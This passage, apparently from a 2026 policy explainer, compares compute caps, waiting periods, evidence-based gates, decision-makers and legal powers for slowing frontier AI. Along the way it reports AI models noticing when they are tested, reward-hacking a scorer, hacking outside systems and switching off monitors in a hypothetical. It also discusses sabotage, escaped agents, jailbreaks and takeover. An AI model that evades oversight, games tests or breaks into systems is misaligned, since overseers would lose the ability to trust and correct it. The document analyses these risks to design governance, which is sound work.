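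To enforce a cap, Larsen and Dean want each lab to log all its computing jobs, classify each one as capabilities research or something else, and publish the totals for an independent auditor to check. They count any work that improves capabilities as capabilities research, even if it also improves safety, and admit that many cases are borderline. For example, a method for making a model's written reasoning clearer would count towards the cap if the clearer reasoning also led to fewer mistakes. This could discourage some useful safety research.

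Leicht thinks input limits are popular because they are easy to measure and agree to, but that labs could game them fairly easily. Dean and Larsen (2026), who invented the proposal, share this concern. They write on its website that the basic audit isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, though extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If this means six percentage points, a lab that reported spending 15% on capabilities research might really be spending 21%, or two-fifths more than it was allowed.

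Other schemes need much the same audit. A lab could evade a waiting period, for example, by running the forbidden model on unmonitored computers. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) therefore proposes that labs begin publishing audited records before anyone has agreed on a limit.

The economist Li Gan questions whether safety research has to take its computing power from capabilities research. In the model in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), a lab can take it from customers instead, so they get less service but new capabilities arrive on time. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, moving computing power from customers to safety early on reduces it to 51%, and if the chance is 25%, it falls to 14%. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capabilities research did better by less than one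 percentage point. Taking computing power from customers is nearly the opposite of the AI Futures Project's advice to give them more. However, Gan's result depends on how much extra computing power improves safety, which nobody has measured well.

### Speed limits and waiting periods

A waiting period slows the cycle in which each model helps build the next. When a lab finishes a better model, its researchers have to keep using older ones for capabilities work until the period ends. The AI Futures Project's third option is a wait of perhaps nine months, and Westover suggests six. Lifland and colleagues argue that, besides slowing research, the wait delays the point at which a misaligned model could sabotage a lab's work or train its successor to share its goals.

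A government could also ban the use of models above a fixed level of ability for AI research. Under a nine-month wait, researchers still get better tools over time, but under a fixed ban they don't unless someone changes the rule.

Amodei's version applies only to models with "significantly greater capabilities", which leaves a loophole. Suppose "significantly" means five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The frontier has recently gained about 1.4 points a month, so a lab that finished a slightly better model every month would never make a five-point jump and so would never have to wait. The rule would work better if it compared each new model with the best one that had already completed its wait.

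In the forum post *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026), Lifland and Dean rate caps on computing power as about as good as waiting periods or slightly better. They would ideally have both, since a cap slows research immediately and a waiting period has more effect in the long run. They think the two policies are close enough in value that supporters should push for whichever is easier to get adopted.

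### An international ban on larger models

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, wants governments to stop development before anyone builds superintelligence. In November 2025 its researchers published a draft agreement for a group of countries led by the United States and China. The agreement would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of what outsiders estimate was used to train GPT-4. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring. Countries would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer, and keep all but small groups of AI chips where inspectors can monitor them.

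People could keep using existing models. The ban would begin when the agreement took effect, regardless of the latest test results, and last until development could continue without the danger of catastrophe. MIRI's researchers concede that the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist yet.

The table compares the main schemes.

| Scheme | What starts it | What it restricts | Evidence it needs |
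|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's gate | A model crosses a capability threshold without matching protection | Training or use of that model | Capability tests, risk assessments and evaluators' reports |
| Amodei's waiting period | A lab finishes a significantly better model | Use of that model to improve later ones | A comparison with earlier models |
| OpenAI's evolving limits | AI reaches the current ceiling | Further progress | A measure of capability and proof of safeguards |
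| AI Futures Project's pause | A government order | All improvement of frontier models | Audits of what labs' chips are doing |
| AI Futures Project's 15% cap | A fixed date | Computing power for capabilities research | Audited records of computing use |
| AI Futures Project's risk ceiling | Estimated risk exceeds the limit | Whatever raises the risk above it | Outside estimates of risk |
| MIRI's agreement | The agreement takes effect | Large training runs and research towards superintelligence | Tracking of chips and inspections |

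### How much time each measure would gain

The AI Futures Project has used its forecasting model to estimate how long several of these measures would delay the most capable AI. The figures for the first three rows come from Lifland, and those for the last row come from Larsen and Dean.

| Measure | Main assumption | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | Starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement | About 2 months to full automation of AI research, and 3.5 to 5 months to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
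| Waiting period of 14 days | Continues throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks and 4 weeks to the same two milestones |
| Anthropic's six-week delay in training | Other research continues | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| Cap of 15% on capabilities research | Starts in January 2027 | About a year to an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself |

Either waiting period delays the automation of AI research by roughly the length of the wait. It delays the automation of white-collar work by up to twice as long, probably because labs have to wait again with each new generation of models. The 60-to-90-day estimate is on the high side, since Amodei's rule would not cover every small improvement.

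The six-week delay gains only two or three days because Anthropic delayed only pretraining. Its researchers can keep looking for better methods and use them when training starts in January. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the gain.

All these figures are uncertain. Lifland's estimates for the 60-to-90-day wait fall in the middle of a wide range of outcomes, and Larsen and Dean call theirs rough. The milestones also differ, so the cap may not be exactly six times as effective as the longer waiting period. The group that made the estimates is campaigning for strong limits, including the cap that comes out best. The large differences between measures are more believable than the exact numbers. Larsen and Dean think even the year gained by the cap would probably be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use it to agree on something more durable.

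### What Anthropic did without a trigger

Anthropic said that no incident prompted its six-week delay, which was one of several steps it took in the same period. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying that the company had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and improved its monitoring. The company also stopped the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse.

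Anthropic also moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities work to alignment, security and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. Safety and security researchers may still use a new model during its 14-day wait, which Amodei says may become longer.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much these steps slowed the company. In the forum thread *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one reader wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining a set of models and would have spent the next few weeks on the later stages of training them anyway. Another replied that somebody would probably blow the whistle if the announcement were a cover for racing ahead. Audited records of computing use could show whether the company really slowed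 down.

ABC News reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. This is weak evidence against the fear that any talk of slowing down will drive investors away, since it covers only one day of trading.

### The argument against waiting

Westover argues that safety cases are the wrong basis for a slowdown at present, even though risk assessment is useful. Part of the argument would hold even if a test could perfectly predict whether using a model would cause direct harm. A lab that has almost built a dangerous model is already a target for thieves, who could steal its methods and finish building the model themselves. A gate based only on whether the lab's own use of the model is safe would miss this danger.

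Amodei's gate partly addresses this objection because it also covers training and requires security to keep up with capability. Westover acknowledges an argument for going further before stopping, which is that labs might become secure sooner if they first built models that could help them. Anthropic's experience offers some support for this. According to Parekh, the company found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its systems, and its own models did much of the searching.

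Westover's second argument is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable of great harm is safe. Reviewers would therefore have to rely on judgement, under pressure from labs and investors to say yes. Westover expects them to approve dangerous models, so that labs would carry on as before but with official endorsement. Reviewers might also favour some labs over others for reasons unrelated to safety.

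This kind of failure has happened before. The FAA certified the 737 MAX after delegating much of the work to Boeing's own employees, and two of the aircraft later crashed. Reviewers of AI models would have a harder job, because a model may detect that they are testing it. Anthropic's checks did not reveal how badly Mythos 5 would behave on the real internet, and a safety case based on those checks might have looked convincing.

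Waiting for a trigger can also make it harder for rivals to cooperate. Competitors and foreign governments have little reason to believe a promise to stop when things become dangerous, because making it requires no immediate sacrifice. Slowing down now is more convincing because it is expensive. The trigger might also come with little warning, leaving countries too little time to negotiate.

Finally, Westover thinks present evidence already shows that developing AI at full speed is unsafe. Westover's examples are the attack on Hugging Face and embarrassing security failures at the labs, including one that let researchers from a start-up called Cathedral get inside Anthropic. Westover wants the US to limit AI research now and use the time to make the labs secure, develop a science of risk assessment and seek an international ban.

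Anthropic's record suggests that a company can meet a trigger without much happening. In June 2026 Anthropic called for a coordinated, verifiable way to slow development if AI began improving itself faster than society could manage (The Next Web, *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*). Constantin notes that by November Anthropic had said it met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI. But under Anthropic's policy, crossing the threshold requires a delay only if its competitors are far behind or well protected. A 14-day wait followed, as did a delay that Amodei did not attribute to any trigger.

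### The case for gates based on evidence

Standing limits affect careful and careless labs alike. Under a 15% cap, a lab gains nothing from better containment, because its research budget stays the same. At a gate, a lab can go ahead once it has shown that its protections are good enough, so it has a commercial reason to improve them. This is Amodei's main reason for preferring gates. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, also favours blocking internal use of models over moving computing power to other purposes.

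Limits on computing power are also a crude way to reduce danger. They restrict harmless improvements, such as better translation, along with better hacking, but leave labs free to look for algorithms that achieve more with fewer chips. Labs can get around a gate too, by testing half-heartedly or hiding bad results, but a reviewer who examines the finished model has some chance of noticing that it is more dangerous than its developer said, while an auditor who counts chip-hours has none.

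Another objection is that a standing limit does harm whether or not the danger is real. A year's delay would postpone medical advances along with the risks. It might also reduce the American lead over China, although Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the reduction would be small because the US has about nine times as much computing power for AI. Westover worries that gates could hold back American labs for too long and let an adversary get ahead. But a standing limit carries at least as great a risk of this, because it doesn't end just because a lab has made its models safe.

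The AI Futures Project partly agrees with supporters of gates, since it regards a well-run risk ceiling as the ideal. Lifland expects endless disputes over individual decisions, but he still wants governments to be able to block dangerous models because the alternative is trusting companies to judge their own risks. So he and Westover object mainly to relying on gates now, before the science is ready.

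### When waiting for evidence is worthwhile

Whether to wait depends on how good the gate is and how likely the danger already seems. In the earlier example, a slowdown causes a loss of 1 and prevents a loss of 10 if the danger is real, so starting immediately is worthwhile when the chance of danger is above 10%. If developers instead slow down only once a gate detects the danger, and detection comes late, the slowdown might prevent a loss of only 5.

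| Dangerous models the gate catches | Safe models it wrongly stops | Loss prevented after a correct alarm | Waiting for the gate is best if the chance of danger is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 10 | 0.6% to 68% |
| 80% | 20% | 10 | 3% to 31% |
| 80% | 20% | 5 | 6% to 12% |
| 40% | 20% | 5 | never |

Starting immediately is better above each range, and doing nothing is better below it. Waiting is best in most circumstances if the gate is accurate and acts in time. Waiting is never best if the gate is late and misses more than half of dangerous models. Westover's description of today's safety cases resembles the last row, while Amodei, in his plan, assumes something closer to the first two.

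The two sides also disagree about whether labs can learn to build very capable AI safely in the time available. Amodei believes that labs can make the risks very small if they make the right choices. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it, and Lifland thinks that learning to build such AI safely would take many years of slowdown. If Amodei is right, a reviewer will sometimes have good reasons to open a gate, but if Lifland is right, an honest reviewer would keep it closed for years, and labs would be under enormous pressure to get a dishonest approval.

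In practice, their proposals overlap. Amodei's 60-to-90-day wait would apply to every significantly better model regardless of its test results, so he also supports a limit that doesn't depend on evidence of danger. Lifland welcomes the idea but wants a longer wait. A government could therefore start with a 90-day wait and adjust it based on evidence. A serious incident might extend the wait to nine months for every lab with similar models, and a strong safety case might shorten it to 30 days for the lab that presented the case.

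This would also make it easier for reviewers to reject a weak safety case, because the company would only have to wait the full 90 days instead of 30. Reviewers could refuse without putting the whole business at risk, and could ask for better evidence before the wait ends. If a rejection stopped the company's research entirely, they would be under great pressure to accept.

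## Who would decide that a trigger has been met, and what would end the slowdown?

A rule that lengthens every lab's waiting period after a serious incident needs a way to determine which incidents are serious. The labs could vote, an independent evaluator or a government agency could decide, or a test score could trigger the longer wait automatically. These options differ in speed, in how much the people deciding know and what they stand to gain, and in how easily politicians could misuse them.

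### Four possible deciders

The labs know their own models best, but each would be voting on a decision that affects its own revenue. Suppose five labs vote honestly and independently, and each recognises a real danger 80% of the time. If all five must agree, they would start a slowdown in only 33% of the cases where the danger is real. If three votes are enough, the figure rises to 94%, but three labs that are behind could then force a slowdown on two that are ahead. A vote would also carry the legal risk of any agreement between competitors. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that even a worried lab chief can be impartial, and notes that Amodei's concern did not lead Anthropic to delay selling shares to the public.

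An evaluator embedded in the lab could decide faster. The researchers from METR and Redwood Research had six days at OpenAI to investigate the attack on Hugging Face, and an embedded evaluator could have started before anyone arranged a visit. Anthropic promised in September to admit such evaluators, and Amodei writes that it has since begun working with them.

Amodei compares these evaluators to the examiners who work inside banks. Karpf objects that bank examiners have an effect only because serious government penalties back them up. Evaluators at labs today have no such penalties behind them.

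Evaluators can also have a conflict of interest if the lab chooses and pays them. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues studied this problem in Gujarat, India, where factories hired the auditors who measured their pollution. Auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for airborne particles, but the true figure was 59%. In an experiment, the researchers assigned auditors to some plants at random, paid them from a common fund and had a second team repeat some measurements. False reports of compliance fell by 80%, and those plants polluted less. Labs could likewise pay into a fund that assigns their evaluators, though few people are qualified to do the work.

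A government agency can compel every lab to stop. In January 2003 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) suspended 27 American gene therapy trials after a second child in a French trial developed a leukaemia-like illness. All 27 used the same kind of virus to put genes into blood stem cells. Expert advisers met the next month, and the FDA eased the suspension in April.

The FDA had specialist staff and clear authority over the trials. The Patriot Post's *Amodei Says, 'Regulate Me, Please!'* (2026) points out that governments have spent decades studying plane crashes and the effects of drugs, whereas Amodei admits that researchers understand only "a tiny fraction" of what goes on inside models. This is a good argument against asking an agency to judge whether advanced AI is safe in general, but a weaker one against asking it whether a second team reproduced a particular result, because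 the agency could rely on the evaluators' expertise.

Political abuse is a more serious worry. Londoño (2026) argues in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* that the US government's power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits and puts constitutionally protected expression at risk. An official with the power to stop a lab over a vague danger could use it to punish the lab for criticising the president.

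An automatic rule leaves officials less room for favouritism, but someone still has to run the test, report the score, and interpret any incident that the rule's drafters did not foresee.

| Decider | Speed | Expertise | Conflict of interest | Openness to political abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labs by vote | Slow if they disagree | High | Severe | Low, but labs can use it against rivals |
| Independent evaluator | Days, if already inside | High, but scarce | Depends on who pays | Low if officials don't appoint it |
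| Government agency | Hours to months | Low at first | Small | High without clear limits |
| Automatic rule | Immediate once there is a score | Fixed when written | Mainly during drafting | Mainly when someone changes the threshold |

The best arrangement would probably divide the work between evaluators and an agency. Evaluators would establish what a model did, and a fixed rule would require a short stop after a confirmed finding. The agency would have to justify any longer stop. The labs would give evidence but have no vote.

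### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's new term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that companies should set up:

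- controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from entering outside systems in unintended ways
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the other three and makes sure the company fixes the problems

The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and suggested that about 10 people would watch over it. The accord sets no penalty and gives nobody outside a company the power to stop a model. An auditor who found a serious danger would report it to that company's directors, but none of the four layers requires anyone to tell the other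 signatories, or requires those signatories to slow down.

*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Independent directors might take such warnings more seriously, but they also answer to shareholders.

Still, the accord, which Amodei told reporters was only "a start", could help to create a trigger. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, which could include a common test. They also accepted that it might make sense to turn the four layers into law.

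### Who can legally stop a model

No American law was written to let an agency stop several labs because of evidence found at one. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It also protects employees who report catastrophic risks. The state can seek fines, but the law gives it no power to halt a model. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois as transparency laws, and proposes a regulator like the one for aviation.

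In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would bar developers from releasing an advanced model unless they took part in a federal testing programme, with fines of at least $1 million a day. The bill would restrict each developer separately, so a bad result at one lab would not restrict other labs.

European law goes further. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model from the EU market, and to fine it up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission could do this to several developers if it had grounds for concern about each one, but it can't order a lab in California to stop training. Developers who sign the EU's code of practice commit to assess serious risks and not to proceed when those risks are unacceptable. Each developer judges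 this for its own models, and the code has no provision for developers to stop together.

According to Parekh, Amodei's plan would let a US agency block training as well as release, under a defined administrative process meant to prevent arbitrary and secretive decisions. When Amodei called in June for a power to block dangerous releases, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that his ideas went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington. Parekh notes that Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027 and are preparing broad AI legislation, but a bill would still need the president's signature. Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas. California could then add a power to halt models without waiting for Congress.

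Courts might limit the government's power to order a slowdown. *Governing AI R&D*, a legal analysis from 2025, concludes that authority to constrain research must come from Congress. It also treats a system for classifying AI research as a classic prior restraint, in which the government blocks speech before publication. American courts rarely allow this. An order to stop a training run would be easier to defend than an order not to discuss a method, because it restricts what a lab does with its computers rather than what it says.

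### The order of June 2026

The US government has already stopped one lab's models without a law written for that purpose. On 12 June 2026, the Trump administration placed export controls on Anthropic's newly released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company shut off access. Lambert (2026) writes that officials told Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals and users abroad. The government acted because of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. According to Masnick (2026), Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors, tipped off the government.

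Leicht writes in *Locked Down* that the stop ended only after "agonising rounds of negotiation". Anthropic had to show officials how its classifiers, programs that detect dangerous requests, made Fable refuse them.

The episode shows that a government can act within hours. But without an agreed standard, Anthropic could not know in advance what would cause a stop or what would end it. The administration's unpublished framework for evaluating models has not solved this problem. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) describes the framework as licensing in practice, and in October outsiders still did not know which models it covered.

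Officials could apply an export control to a whole class of models, which would cover several labs at once. But export controls restrict who may receive a technology, so a team made up entirely of Americans could keep training.

### The incident hotline with China

In September 2026, during President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. An American agency could use it to warn Chinese officials about a flaw that Chinese labs might also have, or to explain that a cyberattack came from an escaped AI agent, not the US military.

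A hotline carries messages but leaves each government to decide what to do, and it works only if the other side answers. After the US shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary. Trump said of further cooperation on AI, "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading", as quoted by Rugaber and colleagues. The hotline could be more useful if both sides agreed in advance to send the details of a test along with the warning, so that the other side could repeat the test.

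### Reasons to test less, report less or exaggerate

If a bad result at one lab would make every lab pause development, each lab has a reason not to look for one. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a lab's new model has a dangerous tendency. A thorough test would find the tendency 80% of the time, and a quick test 20% of the time. If finding it leads to a pause that costs the lab $100 million, the lab's expected loss from a pause is $8 million with the thorough test and $2 million with the quick one.

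Suppose an outside evaluator repeats the thorough test on half of all models, and a lab pays a fine whenever the evaluator finds something the lab missed. If the tests err independently, the fine must be above 150 for the lab to do better by testing thoroughly. If the evaluator tests every model, a fine above 25 is enough. The stop then comes 8.4% of the time after the lab runs a quick test and 9.6% after a thorough one, so the lab gains little by choosing the quick test. Mandatory outside tests of every model therefore work better than occasional inspections with heavy fines.

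Tests can't find everything, so a scheme also needs labs to report what happens when their models are in use. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents. But LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI did not report an incident in May 2026 involving RubyGems, a repository of free software, and has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about a breach of an Australian health portal in June. LawAI suggests that uncertainty about what the duty covers may be part of the reason. It recommends interpreting the duty more broadly and giving developers stronger incentives to report voluntarily.

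Aviation offers a model for such incentives. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report mistakes in confidence to NASA, which has no power to punish them. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within 10 days, the aviation regulator normally does not penalize them. An AI scheme could similarly waive the fine for a lab that reports an incident within a day, though it should still enforce the stop. Employees and embedded evaluators who report incidents would need protection too, because the lab's managers may want to keep incidents quiet.

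A lab that is about to lose its lead could exaggerate a jailbreak of a competitor's model to gain a few weeks. Amazon's tip in June was hard to interpret because Amazon had invested in Anthropic but also sold its own models. Officials don't need to work out an informant's motives if a second evaluator can reproduce the finding. A report should therefore trigger an attempt to replicate the finding, not a slowdown. The evaluators who attempt this should have no financial tie to either lab, and anyone who knowingly makes a false report should pay for the disruption.

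### Three ways to end a slowdown

A slowdown with a fixed expiry date can end without any evidence. Labs know how long it will last, and no official can prolong it by doing nothing. But the danger may remain when it expires, so a fixed date suits a short stop meant to give investigators time to gather evidence.

Confirming that a defect has been repaired takes many test runs. A model that misbehaves in 1% of runs still has a 5% chance of getting through 299 runs without misbehaving. So 299 clean runs support the conclusion, at the usual 95% confidence level, that the true rate is below 1%. If the model suspects a test in 43% of runs, as Anthropic found with Mythos 5.2, testers who exclude those runs need about 525 in total. They also need situations that the lab did not use in retraining, because the model may have learned only to pass the old test.

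Repeated attempts to pass the test weaken this result, as they do for a score near a threshold. A model that still misbehaves 1% of the time has a 23% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. The rule could limit the number of attempts or require a longer test after each failure.

Requiring an accepted safety case places the greatest demands on a lab. The lab has to explain why the model misbehaved, show that the repair addresses that cause, and say what would contain the damage if the repair failed. Reviewers need test results, training records and access to the model. This requirement suits a danger that no single test can measure, but it gives reviewers more discretion and labs more reason to pressure them. Some developers may also be unable to meet it. Leicht argues that the safeguards that satisfied the administration in June would not work for a model with public weights, because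 users can remove them with further training.

Some slowdowns would end for reasons unrelated to a defect. Lifland would resume research if talks with China failed. Somebody would have to judge when that had happened, because no safety test could show it.

### When time runs out

Whichever side benefits when a deadline passes has a reason to delay. If the stop then lapses, a lab can be slow to provide access. If the stop continues, an agency can avoid a difficult decision by never finishing its review.

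The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework in which CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, would have to evaluate models before release but could not block them. A developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline, so the requirement would have force only if CAISI had enough staff and tools to meet its deadlines. The institute adds that government-run tests might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors, since there are only about five frontier labs.

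Drug regulation sets different defaults depending on the stakes. A company may start testing a new drug in people 30 days after applying unless the FDA objects, but it can't sell the drug until the FDA approves it. An AI rule could also depend on who caused the delay. If a lab withheld access, its work would remain stopped. If the evaluator had full access and still missed the deadline, the lab could resume most of its work but not use the suspect model for research.

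Courts make emergency orders harder to extend each time. A federal judge can block someone's actions within hours, without hearing from them, but the order lasts at most 14 days. The judge can extend it for up to another 14 days with good reason, and anything longer normally requires a hearing or the other side's consent. This lets judges act quickly on weak evidence but not impose a long stop because of it.

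### An illustration from first result to release

The following example uses invented numbers, and no government or lab has adopted the procedure it describes. The example assumes a law that covers five American labs, an evaluator embedded in each, and a second evaluator whose access the labs arranged in advance.

On Monday morning, the evaluator at Lab A finds that the lab's newest model switched off a monitor in 5 of 50 routine programming tasks. Lab A stops using the model. The evaluator tells the agency and the second evaluator the same day, while the other four labs continue as before.

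The second evaluator has 72 hours to reproduce the finding. It rebuilds the test with different software, tries it on a model known to be harmless, and runs each lab's newest model 200 times. If a model switches off monitors in 10% of runs, 200 runs will almost certainly show it, but if it does so in only 1%, there is a 13% chance that none of the 200 will.

On Thursday the rule offers three outcomes:

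- If the harmless model also appears to fail, the evaluators check the test for a fault. Lab A resumes once they have found one and published it.
- If only Lab A's model fails, only Lab A stays stopped.
- If another lab's model fails too, all five labs stop frontier training for 14 days and stop using their newest models for capabilities research. They may still serve customers with older models and do safety work.

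Suppose Lab A's model fails 18 times, Lab B's fails 11 times and the other three labs' models never fail. The 14-day stop begins for everyone, because two labs share the problem and 200 clean runs can't rule out a failure rate of up to 1.5% at the others. Each of the three can leave early by completing 99 more clean runs, for a total of 299. All three finish by the following Tuesday, so they lose five days.

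Labs A and B retrain their models. Lab A's model completes 299 clean runs in new situations by day 12, and the lab resumes training. Lab B's model fails twice, so Lab B must find out why and restart the count. On day 14 the agency extends the stop by another 14 days for Lab B alone and publishes its reasons. If the question is still unresolved on day 28, the agency must convince a court that the danger justifies a longer stop. Otherwise Lab B may resume training, but it may not use the failed model for research until a new version passes.

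A mistaken stop would do limited harm under this procedure. The frontier has recently advanced by 16.6 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so even a stop lasting the full 14 days would hold it back by only about 0.6 points.

The 72-hour limit is probably the hardest part to meet. Evaluators could realistically replicate a result on an hour-long programming task in that time, since they can run many copies at once, but not behaviour like that of OpenAI's agents, which spent days trying to make a scorer accept their cheating. For such cases, the rule could allow 10 days for replication and, in the meantime, forbid every lab from running large groups of agents without a person watching them.
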